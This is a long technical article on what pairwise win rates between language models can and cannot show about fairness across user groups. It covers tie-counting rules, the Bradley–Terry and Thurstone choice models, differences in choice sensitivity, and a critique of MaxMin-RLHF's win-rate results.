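# What pairwise win rates can and cannot show about fairness across user groups

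## Group win rates and the fairness claims built on them

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Many requests, such as those for advice, an explanation or a draft letter, have no single correct answer, so developers often compare replies instead of marking them right or wrong. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge decides which answer is better. A model's pairwise win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins against a specific opponent.

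People want different things from an answer, so a model that pleases most users may serve the rest poorly. Researchers therefore also compute win rates separately for groups of users, defined by country, age, language or stated preferences, and treat the results as evidence about fairness. If a model wins 58 percent of comparisons in one group and 45 percent in another, it seems to serve the second group worse, but whether it does depends on how the researchers measured the win rates and what they mean by serving a group fairly.

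### From one comparison to a group win rate

In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads a prompt and two answers, one from the model under test and one from a reference model, then picks one or, in many designs, declares a tie. Researchers compare the other models against the same reference model, which some papers call the baseline or the anchor. The judge may be the user, another person or another language model.

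*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 to 40 percent of contests ended in a tie in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. Researchers count ties in different ways. They usually treat a tie as half a win, as does *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a study of preferences across demographic groups. *Personalized Soups* (2023) drops ties and divides wins by wins plus losses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a "win–tie rate", which counts a tie as a success. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither side.

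This sounds like bookkeeping, but it can reverse a comparison between groups. Take two invented groups that each judge 100 pairs of answers:

| Tie rule | Group A: 40 wins, 35 ties, 25 losses | Group B: 55 wins, 5 ties, 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Dropped | 61.5% | 57.9% |
| A success | 75% | 60% |
| A win for neither side | 40% | 55% |

Real user groups may well record ties at different rates. Tang and colleagues found that ties were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly predicted ties. A group that asks a larger share of simple factual questions would then record ties more often, regardless of how good the models are.

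To get from single comparisons to a rate, one has to average over people and over prompts. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, define a group's preference for one answer over another as the share of its members who prefer it. Write this as $p_g(y \succ y' \mid x)$, where $g$ is the group, $x$ the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ the two answers; with ties allowed, a tie adds one half. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate as the average of such a preference over the prompts, over the answers the model tends to give, and over the answers the reference tends to give. Together these yield the group win rate of a model $M$ against a reference model $R$:

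$$W_g(M,R)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim R(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p_g(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. Researchers estimate this quantity from a sample of prompts, usually with one answer per model and a limited number of judges, and report the mean outcome (1 for a win, one half for a tie, 0 for a loss). If the groups write their own prompts, $D$ also differs from group to group, so part of any gap between their win rates will come from differences in the prompts.

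Zhang and Ranganath make a serious argument for using win rates. They ask which evaluations of a model follow from comparison data alone, and set two conditions. For one prompt and two fixed answers, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The score must also weight prompts, the model's answers and the reference's answers by how often they occur. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, allowing for an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities. The result holds for a chosen reference and set of prompts. It concerns fidelity to recorded preferences and does not establish how much the answers helped anyone.

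Win rates are worth splitting by group because the overall rate can hide differences between groups. When all groups face the same prompts, the overall win rate is the average of the group win rates, weighted by group size. If a majority of 80 percent has a win rate of 60 percent and a minority of 20 percent has a win rate of 40 percent, the overall rate is 56 percent, even though the minority's rate is below 50. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a starker example with opinion shares, in which two groups of equal size favor an option at rates of 80 and 20 percent. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the population average of 50 percent.

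### Utility, level and gain

Claims about fairness usually concern benefit: how much better off users are for having the model. A comparison does not measure benefit. The standard bridge is utility, a number that stands for how good an answer is for a person, together with an assumption about how utilities produce choices. The most common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their scores:

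$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(y)-u(y'))}}$$

Here $u$ is utility and $\beta$ is choice sensitivity, which is how consistently a given difference in utility decides the choice. Two options with equal utility each win 50 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, an option wins 73 percent of the time if its utility is one unit higher and 88 percent if it is two units higher. The model also uses the win rates from some comparisons to determine others. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A must beat C about 77.8 percent of the time. They add that real preferences need not follow this pattern.

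The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' utilities, so adding ten units to both leaves the probability unchanged. A group's level, $L_g(M)$, is the average utility of the model's answers for that group, and it measures how well the model serves the group in absolute terms. Its gain, $L_g(M)-L_g(R)$, is the change from the reference model's level. A win rate therefore carries some information about gains but none about levels.

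Suppose the reference model gives one group a level of 8 and another a level of 3, and a new model raises these to 8.5 and 4. With $\beta=1$ and answers of constant quality, the new model wins 62 percent of comparisons in the first group and 73 percent in the second. The second group has the higher win rate even though its level is still less than half the first group's.

A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used answers to Pew surveys to adapt four small open models separately to each of 13 demographic groups in the United States. Before and after adaptation, they checked how often a model's preferred stance on unseen questions was the most common stance in its group. With their most effective training method, the match improved for every group. Yet the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened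 on all five dimensions (politics, gender, education, income and marital status), though for education and income the widening could be chance. Democrats began ahead of Republicans and gained more, roughly doubling the gap. Women began behind men, gained about three times as much, and overtook them. The study measured how often opinions matched and did not compare pairs of answers, but a reader who saw only the gains would not know how well the models matched each group after adaptation.

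### Four claims about fairness

Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim about serving diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. For fairness it must also state which quantity is at issue. Researchers use group win rates in support of at least four different claims:

| Claim | Condition | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Every group prefers the new model to the reference | every group's gain is above zero | gains |
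| Groups gain equally | all gains are the same | gains |
| The worst-off group does as well as possible | the lowest level is as high as it can be | levels |
| Groups are equally well served | all levels are the same | levels |

Win rates are best suited to the first claim, because in the Bradley–Terry model zero gain between any two answers means a 50 percent win rate, whatever the choice sensitivity. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the values that people in particular countries had expressed in an international survey, and had evaluators from those countries compare the results with the unmodified model. Their statistical model, which accounts for each evaluator judging ten prompts and each prompt reaching several evaluators, puts the probability of preferring the new version at 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58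 in Brazil. The Brazilian figure is not distinguishable from chance, so the evidence of a preference covers only India and Japan. It also rests on 36 prompts chosen because automated scores for the two models differed most on them. The evaluators were judging which answer was more typical of their country's values, which does not show whether the answer was useful to the person who asked.

Equal gains are harder to establish, because equal win rates imply equal gains only if the groups choose equally sharply, meaning they have the same $\beta$. A gain of half a unit in a group with $\beta=2$ produces the same 73 percent win rate as a gain of one unit in a group with $\beta=1$. Even equal gains preserve any inequality that existed between the groups under the reference model.

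The third claim is about levels, and some researchers measure it that way. *APPA* (2026), which describes a training method for groups with different preferences, computes an alignment score for each group without a reference model and reports the average and the minimum. Others report the worst-group win rate, which is the lowest of the group win rates. This changes the claim, because the group with the lowest win rate is the one that gained least, or least visibly, and in the invented example above that is the better-served group.

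A group's mean score and win rate can move in opposite directions. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports both for a simulated minority that likes positive, concise film reviews. When the minority's share of the training data rose from 10 to 20 percent, one method's mean score with the minority rose from 0.647 to 0.673, but its win rate with the minority against a model trained on the true scores fell from 28.31 to 23.97 percent. Some of the fall may be noise, since the win rates come without error margins. The two measures could also diverge without noise, because a mean score depends on how much better or worse an answer is, while a win rate depends only on how often it is better.

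The fourth claim, equal service, requires measuring the level of quality each group receives. The fairness index in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reaches its maximum of 1 when all groups receive identical rewards. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) scores models directly on 14 games in 30 languages, and finds that across the official languages of the European Union, the scores of the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, range from 69.9 in Greek to 40.5 in Irish. A win rate could not have revealed this gap, because a model that improved on its predecessor by the same amount in Greek and Irish could win equally often in both while the gap stayed the same.

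### MaxMin-RLHF as a worked example

The 2024 paper that introduced MaxMin-RLHF is an example of fairness claims built on group win rates. It starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

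Most developers train one reward model for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also prove that the mismatch between this common reward and the reward suited to a group $g$ is at least proportional to $\epsilon\,(1-\eta_g)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups and $\eta_g$ is its share of the data, so small groups with distinctive preferences fare worst. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and attributes the unfairness to the training objective, so it arises before deployment.

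The effect is large in a simple test with two simulated groups. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8 percent accuracy and the second's with 70.4 percent. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6 percent for the first group and 42 percent for the second, which is worse than random guessing.

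The remedy has two stages. First, an algorithm sorts users into clusters: it assigns each user to whichever reward model best explains that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its own users, and repeats until the clusters settle. Then, at each step of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model in that group's favor. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

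where $\pi$ is the language model, $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$, and the last term is the penalty for straying from the starting model. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. This is the third claim, about levels, with reward standing in for utility (whether one can meaningfully compare rewards from separate models in this way is a further problem).

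A small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, scored film reviews on their levels of positive sentiment, which the majority wanted, and brevity, which the minority wanted. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long-winded reviews, while the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and concise.

The larger experiment measured win rates using simulated users. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, chose between answers under one of six preference prompts, arranged in three opposed pairs: elementary or expert (P1A and P1B), concise or thorough (P2A and P2B), and friendly or unfriendly (P3A and P3B). The groups contain no real people, and how well such simulation represents people is a separate question. For each group, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the base Tulu2-7B, the open model from which training began, on 50 open-ended requests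 that *Personalized Soups* had selected from an existing collection. The judging code came from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which had found a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human win rates across training methods, though only for judges as a whole and not for each group.

The table gives the win rates in percent. The rows below MaxMin are for models trained on a single reward, with group A outnumbering group B by the ratio shown.

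| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

MaxMin reaches win rates of 57.78 percent for the friendly group and 55.56 percent for the unfriendly group, compared with 56.00 and 45.00 percent for training on the 10:1 mix. At face value, the minority gains more than ten points and the majority loses nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that their method produces "socially fairer outcomes".

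They report no error margins, but one can estimate them. The standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent comparisons is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for $p$ near one half and $n=50$ is about 7 percentage points. A 95 percent interval around 55.56 therefore runs from roughly 42 to 69, and one around 45.00 from 31 to 59. The difference between the two has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the difference itself. A comparison prompt by prompt would probably narrow this, since both models answered the same prompts, but it requires the individual outcomes. As for the gap of 2.2 points between the two P3 groups under MaxMin, it amounts to about one prompt in fifty. (More recent work tends to use larger samples: *MixDPO* (2026) tests on 425 examples, for a standard error of about 2.4 points.)

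The number of comparisons behind each cell is uncertain. If ties count as half-wins, 50 comparisons can yield only whole percentages. An entry of 57.78 fits 26 wins out of 45, which suggests that ties were dropped, as in *Personalized Soups*. But 54.50 cannot come from 50 or fewer comparisons under either rule, so GPT-4 may have judged some prompts more than once. Repeated judgments reduce the noise somewhat but do not add prompts.

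Across the three experiments, MaxMin beats the 10:1 model among minority users by 14.9, 10.0 and 10.6 points. The average is 11.8, with a standard error of nearly 6 if the experiments were independent. They share prompts, so the true standard error is probably larger. In two of the three minority columns, the single-reward win rate falls steadily as the minority shrinks, as the theory predicts. It is reasonable to believe that a single-reward model trained on a lopsided mix wins less often with minority users than MaxMin does.

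It is less clear how much of this is due to the MaxMin rule. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate rewards from data with an even split of users. If the MaxMin row rests on that data, it should be compared with the 1:1 row, and there the minority advantage averages 4.3 points, less than one standard error. The split may matter, because when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF needed the minority to make up about 20 percent of the data before the two groups came close to parity.

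The table offers fair support for one comparison of gains, between MaxMin and training on a skewed mix. It does not establish that each group prefers the MaxMin model to the base model: all six entries exceed 50, but none by as much as two standard errors. It cannot show that the two P3 groups gained equally. It also provides no evidence about how well the model serves the worst-off group, which is what the method was built to improve. The P3B users want unfriendly answers, and the base model was presumably trained to be polite. If the base model served them badly, a model that beats it 55.56 percent of the time may serve them only slightly better.

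A reported win rate like 55.56 is several steps removed from how much good an answer does a person. A judge first turns the difference between two answers into a win, a loss or a tie. A tie rule and an average over prompts and people then turn those outcomes into a rate against one reference model. Each step can lose information, starting with the judge's choice on a single pair.

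## What one person's choice between two answers reveals

People who compare the same two answers twice do not always prefer the same one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". These samples are too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable, though they probably are.

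Participants would agree with their own earlier choices 68 percent of the time if each leaned toward one answer in every pair, chose it with a probability of 80 percent, and decided independently each time ($0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$). Win rates can reflect how much better one answer is only because people are inconsistent in this way. If people always chose the answer that was better for them, that answer would win 100 percent of the time whether it was slightly or vastly better. Win rates between 0 and 100 percent measure how large the difference is relative to how much the person's judgment varies.

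### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), turned this idea into a method of measurement. His examples were lifted weights, handwriting samples and children's drawings. He supposed that each option produces an impression of quality in the person judging it, and that this impression varies from one occasion to the next. The average impression is the option's scale value, $S$, and the standard deviation of the impressions is its dispersion, $\sigma$. A person comparing two options forms an impression of each and picks the option with the higher impression. The option with the lower scale value therefore sometimes wins, when its impression happens to be high or the other option's happens to be low.

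The gap between the two impressions varies too. Its average is the difference between the scale values, and its spread depends on both dispersions and on the correlation $r$ between the impressions. The win probability is the chance that the gap falls on the positive side of zero:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\Phi\left(\frac{S_1-S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. A difference of zero gives 50 percent, a difference equal to the spread gives 84 percent, and a difference twice the spread gives 98 percent. Thurstone worked backwards, calculating the difference in scale values from the observed proportion of wins.

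A reader's impressions of the two handwriting samples may be correlated. A reader in a generous mood may see more merit in both, which makes the correlation $r$ positive. A fine sample may also make the other look worse, which makes $r$ negative. If a good mood raises both impressions by the same amount, the reader still makes the same choice.

To solve for the scale values, Thurstone set one option's scale value to zero and used its dispersion as the unit. With $n$ options, that leaves $2n-1$ unknowns (the other scale values, the other dispersions and a common correlation) and $n(n-1)/2$ observed proportions, so the full version needs at least five options. His simplest version, Case V, assumes equal dispersions $\sigma$ and no correlation. It gives $S_1-S_2=1.41\,\sigma z$, where $z$ is the observed proportion expressed in standard deviations. A single win rate against a reference model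 provides one equation, so it can be used only with a version this simple.

Thurstone's companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, shows how much depends on equal dispersions. It describes three handwriting samples, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. Judges prefer the second to the first 71 percent of the time, and the third to the second 71 percent of the time, yet the second difference in quality is 1.5 times the first. In the converse case, two samples are equally far above a third in quality, but one of them is hard to judge. The clear sample beats the third in perhaps 90 or 95 percent of comparisons and the ambiguous one in 70 or 80 percent. Thurstone thought that equal dispersions were a safe assumption for identical-looking weights but an unlikely one for English compositions, which resemble a language model's answers more than weights do.

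*Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that the proportions are not proportions of "correct" judgments, because qualities such as excellence may have no objective counterpart to check the judgments against.

### The Bradley–Terry model beside it

In the model Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each option has a positive strength $\pi$, and option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. Writing the strength as $e^{\beta u}$ gives the logistic formula. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same model for chess in the late 1920s.

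*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen ways of deriving the model. One starts by requiring that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if the odds are 3 to 1 that A is chosen over B and 2 to 1 that B is chosen over C, they are 6 to 1 that A is chosen over C. Another keeps Thurstone's fluctuating impressions but replaces the bell curve with a different distribution. In practice, Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model usually fit data about equally well, and with suitable scaling their predictions always differ by less than one percentage point. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) likens choosing between them to choosing between two standard curves in biological testing.

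$\beta$ corresponds to one divided by Thurstone's spread, so doubling the spread of a person's impressions halves $\beta$. For a group, the spread also includes disagreement among the members, which causes its own difficulties.

### A missing zero and a private unit

Since both models depend only on differences, anyone who fits them must choose a zero point. The statistical review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a constraint on the utilities such as making them sum to zero. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, set the reference model's utility to zero for every user and every task. This is harmless for ranking models, but in a comparison of groups it means that the reference model serves everyone equally well by definition.

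More complex analyses have the same limit. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* estimates an overall score for each of 28 models, then estimates adjustments for each demographic group. These adjustments are centered, so they express deviations from the average preference. A group that found all 28 models excellent could therefore have the same adjustments as a group that found them all poor.

The unit is a separate problem, because choices reveal only the product of sensitivity and utility difference. Researchers in marketing and transport met this difficulty decades ago. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, of logit models, warned that the unit of the utility scale is inversely related to the amount of error in people's choices, and that this was not generally recognized. Suppose that two groups gain equally from a new model,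 by half a unit of utility, but differ in choice sensitivity:

| Gain | Choice sensitivity | Product | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.5 | 62% |

Win rates can therefore differ by 26 points between two groups that gain equally, and can be the same when one group gains four times as much as the other.

Win rates still show which of two models a group prefers, whatever the group's sensitivity $\beta$, because 50 percent always means equality. They also show the ratio between two differences within a group, because $\beta$ cancels. For example, they can show that the difference between models A and B is twice the difference between B and C for one group, and that ratio can be compared with another group's.

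Health researchers use such ratios. A study in eight European countries, *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, gave each respondent a personal sensitivity and expressed the importance of each outcome as a share of the total. These shares can be used to compare what patients and other groups prioritize. But they always add up to one, so they cannot show whether one group cared more about the outcomes overall.

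### Why sensitivity might differ between groups

The missing unit is a problem only if $\beta$ differs between groups. There are several reasons to think it may, some with better evidence than others.

Familiarity with the subject affects how reliably a person chooses between two answers. Someone who knows tax law can see at once which of two answers about a deduction is wrong, while someone who doesn't may be close to guessing. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, note that economists expect choices to become noisier as tasks become more complex, and an unfamiliar subject plausibly makes a comparison more complex. Reading two long answers in a second language should have a similar effect, but this is an argument by analogy, and fluent second-language readers might show no loss.

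Attention matters too, especially when judges are paid by the task. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by the annotator's commitment, which is 1 for the ideal annotator and 0 for one who labels at random. This is a modeling assumption and does not show that groups differ. Researchers usually remove the least attentive judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 first-round judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete answers or abnormal behavior. If such exclusions affect one group more than others, they also change that group's average sensitivity.

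*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2011) tested how consistently people chose in an economic experiment by checking whether their choices could come from a single utility function. High-income and highly educated subjects were more consistent than low-income and less educated ones, men more than women, and younger people more than older ones. Consistency across such choices is not the same as $\beta$ in a comparison of two texts, but the study gives good reason not to assume equal sensitivity between groups defined by age, sex or education.

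Groups may also differ in how readily they declare a tie, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* found such a difference for older users. The study's model follows a method by the statistician Roger Davidson, which treats a tie as a third outcome with its own weight. When ties are not allowed, the group with a gain of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 4 records 88 percent wins. If its members start declaring ties (with Davidson's tie parameter set to 1), they record about 67 percent wins, 24 percent ties and 9 percent losses. Counting ties as half-wins, the win rate falls to 79 percent, although neither the gain nor the sensitivity has changed. Dropping the ties brings it back to 88 percent, but only if people declare ties in the way Davidson's formula describes.

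Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't put their preferences on a common scale, because people can use the same label for different strengths of preference. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators compared videos from six generative models. One of them, a mathematician, chose "much better" in 5.2 percent of comparisons, while an annotator from the visual arts chose it in 62.6 percent. The mathematician treated "clearly better" as the top of the scale. These are two individuals, so their figures don't show how mathematicians or artists in general use the labels.

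### Attempts to measure sensitivity separately

Asking the same person to judge the same pair many times gives a more precise estimate of the win probability, but it only pins down the product of sensitivity and difference, not each one separately. A person who wavers between two answers may be a poor judge, or the answers may be nearly equal. Repeated judgments are also scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. In their methods for recovering average utility from repeated comparisons, they treat $\beta$ as known and the same for everyone.

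Choice researchers have argued over whether statistics alone can separate differences in taste from differences in how randomly people choose. Some held that much of the apparent variety in tastes is variety in randomness. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) tested that view on ten data sets, using a model that lets both vary. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that such models do not separate the two. Choices identify only the product of sensitivity and preference weights. When a model with a separate term for sensitivity fits better, they argue, the reason is that the combined distribution is more flexible. Their argument is hard to refute with choice data alone, since it follows from the model's formula.

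Hess and Rose allow for outside information, such as a second kind of measurement taken from the same people. In tests of language models, a researcher could include pairs in which one answer is plainly broken. If one group rejects the broken answer 98 percent of the time and another 88 percent, the log-odds are about 3.9 and 2.0, which suggests that the first group is roughly twice as sensitive. This inference is valid only if the broken answer is equally bad for both groups and sensitivity to gross errors carries over to fine distinctions. Neither condition is certain to hold. For example, a careful reader may catch every broken answer and still be indifferent to small changes of tone.

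Another approach assumes that the judges share the same underlying preferences. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' ratings of possible answers to mental healthcare questions, gave each annotator an individual offset and slope. The answer preferred by the person who wrote the question sometimes ranked last of the five options without this correction, but always ranked in the top three with it. The slopes can be estimated because the clinicians are assumed to share one set of preferences for each question. That may be reasonable for clinicians, but a fairness study cannot assume that groups have the same preferences.

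### The parallel with forced-choice personality tests

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in personality testing. Many questionnaires ask people to choose which of two statements describes them better, such as "I enjoy parties" or "I finish my work on time", because it is harder to fake a good impression when both are flattering. Each choice adds a point to one trait at the expense of another, so everybody ends with the same total. These scores, called ipsative, rank traits within a person. Someone who is extremely diligent and very sociable may get the same scores as someone who is moderately diligent and rather shy. In a 1970 review, the psychologist Lou Hicks criticized the use of purely ipsative scores to compare people with one another.

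Win rates have the same property when every model is compared with every other. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* scores each model by its expected points against the other 27. The two models in each comparison share exactly one point, so the average score is 13.5, even in a group that dislikes all the models.

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares showed in 2011 that forced choices can yield comparable scores after all, under added assumptions. They went back to Thurstone. Each statement has an appeal that depends on the person's trait, and the person picks the statement with more appeal:

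$$t_i=\mu_i+\lambda_i\,\eta_{a}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the appeal of statement $i$, $\mu_i$ its general attractiveness, $\eta_a$ the person's level on trait $a$, $\lambda_i$ the strength with which the statement reflects that trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ a random fluctuation. A choice between "I enjoy parties" and "I finish my work on time" depends on sociability minus diligence. If the second statement is instead "I often leave work unfinished", the choice depends on sociability plus diligence. The two choices together can be used to estimate both traits. The method works best when questionnaires mix statements keyed in opposite directions like this, and it requires each statement to have the same $\mu_i$, $\lambda_i$ and amount of fluctuation for everyone.

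In comparisons between models, answers would replace statements and a group's tastes would replace traits. This is partly feasible. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user values each of several qualities in summaries, captions and stories from pairwise choices alone. They set the scale by making each user's weights sum to one. This is sensible for personalizing a model, but it gives every user the same total weight, so it cannot show who cares more overall.

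Inferring how well a group is served takes stronger assumptions than inferring its tastes. We would have to assume that an answer is worth the same to any two groups with the same tastes. People who can call a doctor and people who cannot may prefer clear medical advice to vague advice by the same margin, but any competent answer is worth far more to those who cannot. Both answers in every pair have that extra worth, so it cancels out, and no choice of pairs can recover it. The assumption of equal fluctuation is also doubtful here, because it amounts to assuming equal choice sensitivity.

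### Testing for measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the underlying trait have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. *Position* (2025), a paper on using human tests for AI systems, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a case where it fails. Some bias scores depend on the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text. Software splits the same content into different numbers of pieces in different languages, so the scores for different languages are not in the same units.

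Measurement invariance has weaker and stronger forms. Metric invariance requires that a given difference in the trait shift scores by the same amount in every group, though the starting points may differ. Strong invariance also requires the same starting points. In pairwise comparisons, metric invariance means that choices are equally sensitive in every group, which would make gains comparable across groups. Comparing levels would also require a common zero, and no test based on choices between two answers can check for one.

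Such tests can check whether groups have the same pattern of preferences. Bradley describes a procedure for comparing demographic groups or individual judges. It fits the model once to everybody's choices and once to each group's, then tests whether the separate fits are better by more than chance would explain. In his small example, two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair. Pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which suggests no preference. But the first taster gave them 1, 7 and 7 wins, and the second gave them 7, 5 and 3. The test statistic for disagreement is about 8.5, and values above 6 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

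Bradley–Terry trees, which Carolin Strobl, Florian Wickelmaier and Achim Zeileis introduced in 2011, search for groups, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them beforehand. The procedure fits one model to everyone and checks whether its scores are stable across each recorded characteristic, such as age or sex. If they are not, it splits the sample on the characteristic with the clearest instability, at the cut that most improves the fit, and repeats this within each part. A researcher could find, for example, that the important division is between beginners and experts rather than between countries.

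A split between two groups of users doesn't establish why they differ. Suppose one group's log-odds of preferring models M and N to the reference are 2 and 1, and another's are 0.5 and 0.25. A tree with enough data would separate the groups, although the second group's figures are just the first group's divided by four. The second group may gain as much from the models but be a quarter as sensitive to those gains, or it may be equally sensitive and gain a quarter as much. If its figures were 0.5 and 1 instead, no difference in sensitivity could explain them, because the groups would disagree about which model is better.

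Davis and colleagues set out a stepwise test of whether two groups have the same preferences and differ only in consistency. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then a common model, then a common model in which one group's scores may all be multiplied by the same factor. If only the last fits as well as the separate models, the usual conclusion is that the groups share preferences but differ in consistency. An analyst can wrongly reach this conclusion when one group chooses at random, because a multiplier near zero makes any preferences look like guessing. Davis and colleagues showed this using 318 respondents to an environmental survey, 68 of whom appeared to have chosen at random, and 5,000 simulated data sets with one orderly and one random group. They recommend reporting each group's multiplier and rescaled preferences, and found that the multiplier's precision mattered more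 than its size.

The stepwise test also needs at least three models. Three models give two independent differences per group, so one can be used to set the multiplier and the other can then be checked. A study that compares one new model with one reference model has only one difference per group. If both groups prefer the same model, some multiplier will always account exactly for any difference between their win rates, so the data cannot provide evidence against the claim that the groups gained equally.

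## Why the answer that wins most often may not help a group most

The answer with the highest win rate in a group may not help that group most, because a win counts the same whether the judge prefers the answer slightly or strongly. This would be true even if everyone in the group had the same known choice sensitivity and researchers could place everyone's utility on one scale from 0 to 1.

Take 100 people who compare a new model with the reference model. Sixty of them gain 0.1 from the new model and the other forty lose 0.8. With $\beta=20$, each of the sixty chooses the new model 88 percent of the time, and the forty almost never choose it:

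$$\text{win rate}\approx 0.6\times 0.88+0.4\times 0\approx 0.53$$

$$\text{average gain}=0.6\times 0.1-0.4\times 0.8=-0.26$$

The new model wins most of the comparisons, yet it makes the group worse off by about a quarter of the whole scale.

A single user who asks 100 questions will produce the same two numbers if the new model is a little more pleasant on 60 of them and badly wrong on the other 40.

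### Why strong preferences count for so little

The win rate averages people's chances of choosing the new model. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s gain and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, the win rate is the left side of this expression, and only the right side depends on the average gain alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\beta d_i)\big]\;\neq\;\sigma\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[d_i]\big)$$

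The two sides differ because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. In the example, a person who loses 0.2 chooses the new model only 1.8 percent of the time, so making the loss four times as large can reduce that person's contribution by at most 1.8 percentage points. A person with the group's average change, a loss of 0.26, would choose the new model about once in 180 comparisons, but the group chooses it 53 times in 100.

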